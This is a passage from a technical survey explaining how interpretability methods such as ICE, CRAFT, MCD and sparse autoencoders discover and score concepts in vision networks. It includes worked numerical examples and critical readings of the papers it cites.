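Later papers disagree about which factorization ICE uses. In its summary of discovery methods, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) lists ICE under the PCA constraint and a later method, CRAFT, under the non-negative constraint. But the ICE paper recommends NMF and tests PCA as an alternative. Fel, Boutin and colleagues list ICE under both PCA and NMF. Rocchi and colleagues also write that the coefficients are non-negative in all the methods they list, but PCA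 coefficients can be negative, like the −1.17 in the example.

The mix-up affects how to read at least one comparison. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) includes a baseline called "ICE" that uses PCA, so its results don't show how MCD compares with the version of ICE that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### CRAFT: crops, recursion and maps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but it prepares the patches differently and adds two steps after the factorization. To explain a class, CRAFT starts with the images that the network predicts as that class, whatever their true labels, because using only correctly classified images could hide the network's mistakes. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked to the researchers like dirt and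 ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow.

CRAFT cuts random rectangular crops from the images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Modern networks often train on crops, so these should be more like the network's training images than a tyre on a grey background is. A crop may contain several things, but NMF can divide its activation among several concepts. CRAFT averages each crop's activation over all grid positions, which gives one row of $A$ per crop, and then factors $A$ into concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues use 25 concepts in all their experiments.

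They argue that the averaging makes the concepts independent of location, whereas ICE would treat grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. ICE's factorization does not require this, because each position is its own row and the row does not include the position's coordinates. Both patches of grass can therefore share a direction, and ICE would separate them only if the network represented them differently.

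Once the dictionary exists, CRAFT finds the coefficients $z$ of a new image with activation $a$ by solving

$$\min_{z \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert a - zD \rVert^2 .$$

With the directions $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ from the earlier example, a new activation of $(2, 1)$ has the coefficients $(0.5, 0.5)$. Finding coefficients for fixed directions is easy for a computer. Finding $Z$ and $D$ together is much harder, so CRAFT alternates between them, improving one while it holds the other fixed, until the error stops falling. The result may not be the best possible factorization, and there may be several equally good ones. For example, if two patches have the activations $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, using those two vectors as the directions rebuilds the patches exactly, but so does using $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both pairs give zero error, so we can't use the error to tell which pair the network uses.

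Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, but are reassured that their experimental results varied little between runs. In these experiments, they measured how the class score changed as they removed or added concepts. Two different dictionaries could produce similar changes in the score, so the low variation is only indirect evidence that the concepts themselves are stable.

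#### Splitting a concept that is too broad

A classifier's last layers pull images of the same class together so that a simple boundary can separate the classes. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that different concepts can merge in the process, leaving a direction whose example crops have no obvious common theme. CRAFT's answer is to factor again at an earlier layer:

1. Choose a concept that is hard to understand.
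2. Take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it.
3. Compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer, where the concepts may still be separate.
4. Factor the new activations to get sub-concepts.

The analyst can repeat this as often as necessary, which produces a tree of concepts for each class. The procedure does not detect when a concept is too broad, so a person has to judge this from the crops.

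Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the recursion on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. In the first task, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. With sub-concepts instead of the original concepts, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% for the experts and from 61% to 67% for the non-experts. Only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose which of the two it fitted better. Experts and non-experts both chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This shows that the sub-concepts look more uniform, as one would expect when a large group of crops is split into smaller ones, but not that the network treats them separately.

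#### Locating a concept in the image

Averaging over the grid discards the information about where a concept is, so CRAFT has to recover it. It does this with a saliency map for a concept coefficient instead of a class score. The map requires the derivative of the coefficient $z_k$ with respect to every pixel, which the chain rule splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} .$$

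Ordinary backpropagation gives the second part, the effect of the pixels on the activation. The first part is harder because $z$ is the solution of a minimization problem, and there is no general formula for $z$ to differentiate. CRAFT uses *implicit differentiation*, which works from the conditions that every solution must satisfy. At the minimum, each coefficient is either stuck at zero or at a value where a tiny change no longer reduces the error. Differentiating these conditions gives the change in the solution when the activation changes. For the patch $(3, 0.5)$, raising the second number by 0.1 raises the tarmac coefficient by 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.30, and leaves the tyre coefficient at 0.75.

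With this derivative, almost any saliency method can draw a map for each concept, such as "dirt" or "ski pants", but the maps inherit the faults of the method used. To check the concepts, Fel, Picard and colleagues repeated the extraction on a ResNet50 with random weights. The new concepts were mostly groups of similar colours and looked nothing like the originals, so the results depend on what the network has learned.

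ICE's maps are simpler, but they rely on the assumption that each position in the grid describes the part of the image beneath it. This is reasonable for convolutional networks but less safe for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, argue that the position where a transformer's concept is strongest may be far from the pixels responsible for it. They trace the activation at each position back to the input and label the concept with the pixels that contributed to it. Vielhaben and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that transformers also learn to keep information near its original position. Both can be true to different degrees in different layers, so a heatmap made by enlarging a transformer's grid needs an independent check.

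### MCD: a concept as a subspace

K-means, PCA and NMF represent each concept with one direction. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive. A wheel may look different from the front and from the side, and if the network represents the two views with different directions, a one-direction method has to average them or split them into two concepts. In MCD, a concept is a *subspace*, which consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane.

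MCD treats positions in the grid as patches, like ICE, and groups them with *sparse subspace clustering*, as HU-MCD does with segments. The algorithm tries to write each activation as a combination of as few others as possible. If an activation lies in a plane, two others from the same plane are usually enough to rebuild it, while activations from elsewhere are less useful. The algorithm links each patch to the patches that help rebuild it, then divides the network of links into clusters. Two patches can therefore belong to the same concept even if they are far apart in activation space, which K-means would not normally allow. MCD then applies PCA within each cluster to find the directions that span its subspace, and uses a rule of thumb to choose how many to keep.

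#### What the completeness guarantee means

MCD splits an activation $a$ into one part for each concept and a remainder $a^\perp$, which is perpendicular to all the concepts. At the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, so the score splits in the same way:

$$w \cdot a + b \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w \cdot a^{(k)} \;+\; w \cdot a^\perp \;+\; b .$$

Here $w$ contains the network's weights for the class and $a^{(k)}$ is the part of the activation that belongs to concept $k$. Suppose the activation is $(3, 0.5, 1)$ and the weights are $(1, 2, -1)$. If the only concept covers the first two numbers, it contributes $3 + 1 = 4$ and the remainder contributes $-1$, for a total of 3 before the constant is added. In an image of a police van that Vielhaben and colleagues examined, the concepts looked like windows and livery together, livery alone, blue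 lights, a building and tyres. All five raised the score, and the remainder lowered it.

The contributions always add up exactly to the score, so every part of it is accounted for. But the equation would hold just as well for meaningless concepts, because the remainder takes up whatever they leave. It also assumes that an activation can be divided among the concepts in only one way. Vielhaben and colleagues require that no two subspaces overlap, but that doesn't ensure this. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only there, yet a point in the plane can be divided among them in many ways. The directions of all the concepts together must be linearly independent, which is likely when the concepts use only a small part of the activation space.

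To measure how much the concepts cover, MCD uses the same kind of weight-based completeness score as HU-MCD:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lvert w^\perp \rvert^2}{\lvert w \rvert^2},$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weights outside all the concept subspaces. In the small example, $\lvert w \rvert^2 = 6$ and $\lvert w^\perp \rvert^2 = 1$, so $\eta = 5/6$, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 means that the concepts contain half of the squared length of the weights. It doesn't mean that a classifier using only these concepts would be right half the time, or that they account for half the score of every image.

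#### Fewer concepts, but not fewer directions

Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts each method needs to reach $\eta = 0.5$ for ten ImageNet classes. They used a ResNet50 trained with an updated procedure. Its last layer has 2,048 numbers per position.

| | Concepts | Directions per concept | Directions in total (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
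| MCD with K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

They emphasize that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, but PCA needs the fewest directions in total, as shown in the last column, which multiplies the averages in the first two. MCD gets a short list by putting about 44 directions into each concept. The shorter list is an advantage only if people can recognise such a concept as one thing; otherwise, MCD has only moved the complexity inside the concepts. MCD's subspaces still capture far more of the class weights than chance would, since about 212 random directions would be expected to give a completeness of roughly 0.10.

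The comparison also included two methods that force concepts to be perpendicular, PCA and a variant of MCD. With both, only one concept was clearly active in the images and the rest were faint. For a golden retriever, neither method separated the head from the fur, while standard MCD did. Head and fur usually appear together, so training puts little pressure on a network to represent them with perpendicular directions.

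Concepts may be bounded regions rather than directions or subspaces, which extend forever. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and hypothesises that each of its activations is a sum of several mixtures. These might place a patch near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. Each concept would then be a region around a typical example. The paper's own dictionary still uses directions.

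### Choosing the number of concepts and the layer

All these methods need a rule for choosing $K$. Reconstruction error alone is not enough, because the lowest achievable error never increases as $K$ grows. In the three-patch example, the best single direction for NMF is about $(1, 0.07)$. It rebuilds the tarmac patch $(0, 2)$ as roughly $(0.14, 0.01)$, so the tarmac is almost entirely lost. Two directions rebuild all the patches exactly. Three can too, but the mixed patch may then get its own concept, which is just a combination of the other two.

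In practice, a dictionary with too few concepts is vague, and one with too many splits a single concept into pieces. MCD with K-means needed only 2.7 concepts per class, but they covered large parts of the image and were hard to tell apart. PCA needed 147, most of which were barely active in any image, and a list that long is too much for anyone to read for each of 1,000 classes.

ICE, CRAFT and MCD choose the number of concepts differently. For ICE, Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a target for how well the rebuilt activations preserve the predictions, then searching automatically for settings that meet it. Their user study, however, used 10 concepts per class and showed people the five with the highest weights. CRAFT always uses 25 concepts and recursively splits the broad ones. MCD adds concepts until $\eta$ reaches 0.5, an arbitrary threshold, so the number can vary by class.

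The same number of concepts can also give very different completeness in different networks. For the class "beach wagon", Vielhaben and colleagues found that five concepts gave a completeness of 0.89 in the original ResNet50 and 0.84 in Swin-T, a vision transformer, but only 0.49 in a ResNet50 trained with an updated procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less in that network than three did in the original, even though both have the same architecture. An analyst who used five concepts for both ResNet50s would miss much more in the one with the updated training, and could not tell this from the concepts alone.

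Besides the compromise between textures and objects that ACE faces, the choice of layer affects how exactly a concept's contribution to the prediction can be calculated. Zhang and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer partly because only averaging and a weighted sum follow it in networks such as ResNet50. Each concept then has the same effect on the class score in every image, and MCD relies on the same property to calculate contributions exactly. At earlier layers, a concept's effect can change from image to image, and its contribution can only be approximated. But Fel, Picard and colleagues expect concepts to merge at the last layer, so an analyst who needs exact contributions has to accept broader concepts.

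## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same factorization as the methods above, $A \approx ZD$, but its dictionary normally has many more directions than the layer has numbers. CRAFT uses 25 concepts to describe a layer of 2,048 numbers. The SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses 32,000 concepts for a layer of 768 numbers, but only about eight concepts are active in any one patch.

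### Why a layer may hold more concepts than numbers

A layer with 768 numbers has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so it could represent at most 768 concepts if each needed its own perpendicular direction. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the layer.

Fel, Wang and colleagues start from this idea, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Under it, a layer has many more concept directions than units, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The small overlaps between directions do little harm when eight concepts are active, but they would add up if thousands were. The hypothesis would also explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things, since a layer with more concepts than units has to share units among concepts.

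For example, suppose a layer with two numbers represents three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: tyre $(1, 0)$, tarmac $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and glass $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The directions overlap a lot because two numbers leave little room. But if a patch contains only one of the three, its activation points in that concept's direction, so we can tell which one it is.

### One activation, from encoder to decoder

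An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into concept coefficients $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(aW + b), \qquad \hat a = zD .$$

$W$ and $b$ are the encoder's weights and biases, and $D$ is the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the coefficients to zero. In the simplest version it is ReLU, and training looks for the $W$, $b$ and $D$ that minimize

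$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert a_i - z_i D \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by $\lambda$, so the SAE uses a concept only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Later versions control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero.

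Take the activation $(2, 0.3)$ in the two-number layer. For simplicity, suppose the encoder's weights are the concept directions and it has no biases. The scores for tyre, tarmac and glass are then 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU replaces the negative scores with zero, which leaves $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder computes $2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$, so the squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.2, so the total loss is 0.29.

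A patch with equal amounts of tyre and tarmac is harder to decode. Its activation is $(1, 0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)$, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder finds the right two concepts but at half their true strength, because their directions partly cancel. A trained encoder has its own weights and biases and can partly correct this error.

An SAE's encoder predicts the coefficients for a new activation in one step, whereas NMF has to solve a minimization problem for each one. This makes it practical to train an SAE on hundreds of millions of patches, but the predicted coefficients may not be the best ones for a given activation.

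### One dictionary for every class

CRAFT learns a separate dictionary of 25 concepts for each class. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would make 25,000 concepts, including duplicates such as white fur. An SAE normally trains on the whole dataset, so all white animals can share one direction for white fur. An analyst can then look up everything else that activates that direction, but has thousands of concepts to name instead of the 25 for a single class.

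NMF can also be run on many classes at once. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, two variants that also accept negative activations, on all of ImageNet alongside several SAEs. The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

| | Variance explained | Stability between runs |
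|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the coefficients | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The ordinary SAEs rebuild the activations much better than either form of NMF, but they are much less stable.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

To measure stability, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They then paired each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

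$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k \cdot d'_{\pi(k)} .$$

All directions have length 1, so two identical dictionaries score 1. The TopK SAE scored 0.54. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret the average similarity of 0.54, as a first approximation, as half the concepts surviving a new run and the other half being new. The average doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if every concept had a similarity of 0.54. Either way, someone who uses an SAE to explain a prediction could get a different explanation with another seed. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another, with a similarity of only 0.58.

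As with NMF, several dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well, so the training objective does not prevent this.

#### The Archetypal SAE

The Archetypal SAE, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, restricts where the concept directions can be. Each one has to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ki} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i W_{ki} = 1 .$$

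Here $W$ contains the averaging weights and is not the encoder's $W$. If the only activations are $(4, 0)$ for a tyre and $(0, 2)$ for tarmac, $(2, 1)$ is an allowed direction because it is halfway between them. PCA's direction $(2, -1)$ from the earlier example is not allowed, because no average of the two contains a negative number. Requiring each direction to be an average of activations rules out directions unrelated to anything the network has produced.

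With hundreds of millions of activations, $W$ would be far too large to train. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore use K-means to summarize the activations as 32,000 centres, $C$, and average those. The centres miss the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version allows each direction to move a small distance away from its average:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta .$$

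This relaxed version reached a stability of 0.93 and explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE.

Some of the gain in stability may have other causes. The published pseudocode starts each concept direction at one of the K-means centres, so runs that use the same centres also start from the same dictionary. The directions are also more crowded. Their stable rank, a rough measure of how many dimensions they mainly occupy, is about 6, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues regard this as useful structure, but directions from two crowded dictionaries would be fairly similar even if they represented different concepts.

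Two other tests do not depend on comparing runs. In one, the researchers made collages of four objects from a set, such as a set of gems, and gave each SAE exactly as many concepts as the set had objects. They then checked whether each object had a concept that was active when the object was present. Across four networks, the archetypal versions were right 94% to 96% of the time, and the TopK SAE was right 81% to 83% of the time. The TopK figure is less impressive than it looks because the sets had 9 to 20 objects, and in a set of 20, a detector that always answered "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

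The other test compared the dictionary with the weights a classifier uses for each class. For ResNet50, with 32,000 concepts, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest concept was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version and 0.31 for the TopK SAE. But with 512 concepts for ConvNeXt, another image classifier, the same relaxed setting scored 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the TopK SAE.

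### The concepts in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an Archetypal SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet images to study DINOv2. The SAE's 32,000 concepts explain over 88% of the variance. DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so they trained linear models on its activations to classify images, segment them into labelled regions, and estimate how far away things are. Because these models are linear, they could calculate each concept's average contribution to the output.

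The tasks use largely different concepts. Classification draws on a wide range of them, while segmentation and depth estimation use smaller groups with similar directions.

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They disappear when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. Someone reading a heatmap would think the classifier relies on the grass around a rabbit, when the concept depends on the rabbit. This is an example of the problem with transformer heatmaps that Kim, Han and Kwak describe.

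For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts were all active along the edges of objects. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove cues, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded which concepts changed. They found three main groups of concepts, which respond to converging lines, shadows, and sudden changes in the amount of fine detail. DINOv2 learned these concepts even though it received no depth information in training.

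Some concepts describe the whole image rather than any part of it. Besides one activation per patch, this version of DINOv2 computes four extra ones, called registers, that can store information about the whole image. Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers, and those the researchers inspected included motion blur, lighting and artistic style. A method that cuts out segments of the image, like ACE, would have trouble finding these concepts.

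The study also found problems with the hypothesis behind its method. The directions were farther from perpendicular than random ones would be. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three concepts were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom. Activations therefore seem to have structure that a sparse list of separate directions does not capture, and several papers from 2026 try to identify it.

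### Does an SAE break concepts into fragments?

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) argues that SAEs fragment visual concepts because their training objective treats the concepts in neighbouring patches as statistically independent. The objective sums a separate error and penalty for each patch, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the total.

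That assumption is false for photographs, where grass usually has more grass beside it, and for DINOv2's activations, where a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image. An ordinary SAE might split one lawn among several grass concepts, each with holes in its heatmap, and its training objective would not penalize this.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's coefficients into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$. It adds a term for every pair of neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$:

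$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij} \Big( \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_2^2 \Big).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how strongly the two patches are linked, and $\mu$ scales the whole term. The term favours similar smooth parts and different local parts in neighbouring patches, and a further penalty stops the local parts from growing without limit. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth part from neighbouring patches alone, then uses the local part to describe the rest, such as an edge or a small object.

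Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data with known concepts, comparing it with an ordinary SAE in 300 settings for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. Spatial-SAE did better in 96% of the comparisons on three measures of how well it recovered the true concepts. They did not generate the data from the model that Spatial-SAE assumes, although the data did combine smooth and local patterns. The ordinary SAE had lower reconstruction error in every setting except those with JumpReLU, where Spatial-SAE always had the lower error.

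They then used real DINOv2 activations and ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-labelled regions. For each label, they found the concept that detected it best and compared that concept with a linear classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the concept's score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the classifier's, and a measure of how consistently the coefficients follow the labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

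The second improvement is expected, because the new term rewards agreement between neighbouring patches. The first is better evidence, although large labelled regions also favour smooth heatmaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated the new heatmaps as clearer and more consistent, but no people rated them.

Spatial-SAE's reconstruction is worse mainly for patterns that change quickly from one patch to the next, and Mencattini and colleagues write that concepts are not found there. This conflicts with the DINOv2 study, in which the most important concepts for segmentation were the edges of objects, which change quickly by definition. The local part of Spatial-SAE is supposed to capture edges, but the published results do not show how well it preserves those particular concepts. Thomas Fel is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is partly due to researchers revising their own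 assumptions.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains fragmentation differently. A curve can have any orientation from 0 to 360 degrees, and a network may represent these orientations as points on a loop. An ordinary SAE represents each concept as a single direction, so it has to cover the loop with many concepts, one for each small range of angles.

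They propose *block-sparse featurizers*, which group the directions into blocks of $b$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat a = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g ,$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains $b$ coefficients, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of the three versions, $S$ consists of the $k$ blocks whose coefficients have the greatest overall length, $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$. That length says how strongly the concept is present, and the individual coefficients say which variety of it is present, such as the orientation of a curve. As in MCD, a concept is a subspace.

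On artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching shape, while a single concept from a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. This comparison was almost certain to favour blocks, because one direction cannot reproduce a circle and the data fit the assumptions of block sparsity.

The results on real activations are more informative. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues calculated how many bits each method needs to describe an activation from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The total includes the bits needed to list the active concepts, store their coefficients and correct the remaining error. Grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces the bits needed for the list. With 12 directions in four blocks of three, choosing two active blocks takes 2.6 bits because there are 6 possible pairs, while choosing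 six separate directions takes 9.9 bits because there are 924 possible combinations.

Larger blocks also need more coefficients, so the best size is a compromise. The total was lowest with two to four directions per block, and lower than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. When blocks could have up to 16 directions, the average block used only about three. MCD's concepts, with about 44 directions each, were probably much broader, since MCD tries to cover a class's weights with only a few concepts.

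Two examples show what a block can represent. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, researchers had already found a family of units that each respond to curves at certain angles. One block covered the full circle of curve orientations. In DINOv3, the researchers tested the blocks with twelve computer-generated objects lit by a moving artificial sun. One block's strength followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another's followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object was.

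Blocks also gave smoother heatmaps, even though their objective does not compare neighbouring patches. With 64 active blocks, the maps were about five times smoother when each block had four directions instead of one. So the lack of comparison between patches cannot be the only cause of fragmentation. However, the larger blocks also had four times as many coefficients, and neither paper tests the two remedies against each other. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues expect blocks to be a poor match for language and video.

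### When overlapping directions interfere

If there are more directions than numbers in the layer, some of them have to overlap. Researchers usually measure this interference by the angle between two directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle is only part of the story, because two concepts that never appear together cannot disturb each other's contribution. Their measure, *effective interference*, is

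$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\, \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij} .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both concepts are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their coefficients when both are active. In the two-number layer, tyre and tarmac have an overlap of −0.5. If both are active in a tenth of patches, each with a coefficient of 1, their effective interference is $-0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1 = -0.05$. The negative value means they partly cancel, whereas a positive value would mean they reinforce each other.

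Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 concepts, with 40 active at a time. In the most restricted version, the encoder had no biases and had to use the dictionary directions as its weights. During training, the overlap between directions increased overall, while effective interference fell from its peak. These SAEs separated the concepts that often appeared together and let the others overlap.

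SAEs with an independent encoder kept much more interference, most of it positive. In absolute value, the reinforcing and cancelling interactions added up to roughly 40% to 50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, and their net effect was about 15% to 25%. An analyst who considers each active concept separately would therefore miss a large part of how the SAE rebuilds the activation.

Positive interference could mean that two related concepts share a direction for a good reason, or that the SAE has split one concept in two. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish between these cases, so the result does not show that the concepts are bad. They found similar patterns with images of handwritten digits but did not test a large vision model.

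### Comparing SAE concepts with a human list

Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a large network, so it is hard to tell which of these dictionaries is right. Rocchi and colleagues suggest a partial check using concept bottleneck models, which have a direction for each concept on a human-made list. If an SAE has found something meaningful, a few of its directions should be enough to rebuild the bottleneck model's directions.

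The comparison relies on the *concept cone*, which contains every point you can reach by adding non-negative amounts of a dictionary's directions. The directions $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ give a cone that fills a quarter of the plane. *Coverage* measures how much of the human concepts' directions can be rebuilt by adding non-negative amounts of the SAE's directions, with a penalty for using many of them.

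Coverage turned out to be misleading. On ImageNet with DINOv2, a trained TopK SAE had a coverage of 0.01, while an SAE with random, untrained weights had 0.87. This can happen in the two-number layer because the cone of its three directions, 120 degrees apart, is the whole plane. They can therefore rebuild any direction, whether or not tyre, tarmac and glass mean anything. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage needs to be read alongside other measures. That is reasonable, but a coverage of 0.01 also means that the trained SAE's cone contained almost none of the human concepts' directions, contrary to what they expected.

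Other measures favoured the trained SAE. A linear model predicted the human concept scores from the trained SAE's coefficients with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.27 for the random SAE. Unlike the cone, this model can use negative weights. The difference was much smaller on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, where the trained SAE reached 0.86 and the random one 0.77, so a high $R^2$ on CUB is weak evidence that training found the right concepts.

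The researchers also matched each SAE concept to the most similar human concept, then compared the 20 most active concepts in each image. On CUB, none of the six kinds of SAE scored above 0.14 out of 1. The SAE with a simple penalty and the JumpReLU SAE generally had the best coverage and $R^2$. These two SAEs were much less stable than the Archetypal SAE in the earlier test, so a more reproducible dictionary is not necessarily closer to a human list of concepts.

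Rocchi and colleagues recommend a dictionary about twice as large as the layer, because beyond that size coverage levels off and the average match with human concepts gets worse. The DINOv2 dictionary is 42 times as large as its layer. But Rocchi and colleagues' match score averages over all the SAE's concepts, so every genuine concept missing from the human list lowers it. If the goal is to find concepts that nobody thought to label, a lower score could mean that the SAE has found more of them.

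## Measuring how much each concept contributes to a prediction

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations well and still contain concepts that matter little to the prediction, such as the asphalt under a police van. Every discovery method therefore needs a second step that scores each concept's importance. Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that saliency maps were designed to solve this same problem for pixels instead of concept coefficients, so most saliency methods can also score concepts.

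### Attribution applied to coefficients

Take an image with concept coefficients $z$ and a dictionary $D$, and let $h$ be the part of the network above the chosen layer. Feeding the rebuilt activation into $h$ gives a class score that depends only on the coefficients:

$$y = h(zD).$$

An importance score measures how $y$ responds to changes in one coefficient $z_i$. Four of the formulas that Fel, Boutin and colleagues consider are:

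- *Gradient times input* multiplies the coefficient by the rate at which the class score changes with it:

$$\varphi_i = z_i \, \frac{\partial h(zD)}{\partial z_i} .$$

- *Integrated gradients* replaces that single gradient with the average gradient along a path on which all the coefficients grow together from zero to their actual values. In practice, Fel, Boutin and colleagues average over 30 points:

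$$\varphi_i = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_i}(\alpha z D)\, d\alpha .$$

- *Occlusion* sets the coefficient to zero and records how far the score falls. Here $z_{\setminus i}$ is $z$ with its $i$-th coefficient set to zero:

$$\varphi_i = h(zD) - h(z_{\setminus i} D) .$$

- The *total Sobol index*, which CRAFT uses, multiplies every coefficient by its own random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and measures how much the score varies. The top of the fraction is the variance caused by changing $M_i$ while the other multipliers stay fixed, averaged over their possible values:

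$$\varphi_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(h((z \odot M)D) \,\big|\, M_j,\, j \neq i\big)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(h((z \odot M)D)\big)} .$$

TCAV uses only the gradient. By the chain rule, $\partial h(zD)/\partial z_i$ equals $\nabla h(zD) \cdot d_i$, which is TCAV's directional derivative apart from a factor equal to the length of $d_i$. TCAV keeps only the sign of this derivative and reports the share of images where it is positive.

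All these scores describe the rebuilt activation $zD$, not the original one, so they leave out the contribution of anything the dictionary fails to rebuild.

### An example with a linear last layer

In many classifiers, the class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the second-to-last layer. The earlier example used the directions $(4, 0)$ for tyre and $(0, 2)$ for tarmac, so a patch with coefficients 0.75 and 0.25 has the activation $(3, 0.5)$. If the class weights are $(1, -1)$ with no constant, the patch's class score, or *logit*, is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$.

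| | Tyre | Tarmac |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −0.5 |
| Occlusion | 3 | −0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| TCAV score for the class | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give contributions of 3 and −0.5, which add up to the logit. (In their derivation for a linear layer, Fel, Boutin and colleagues give integrated gradients half this value. The extra factor of one half is a slip, but it doesn't affect the ranking.)

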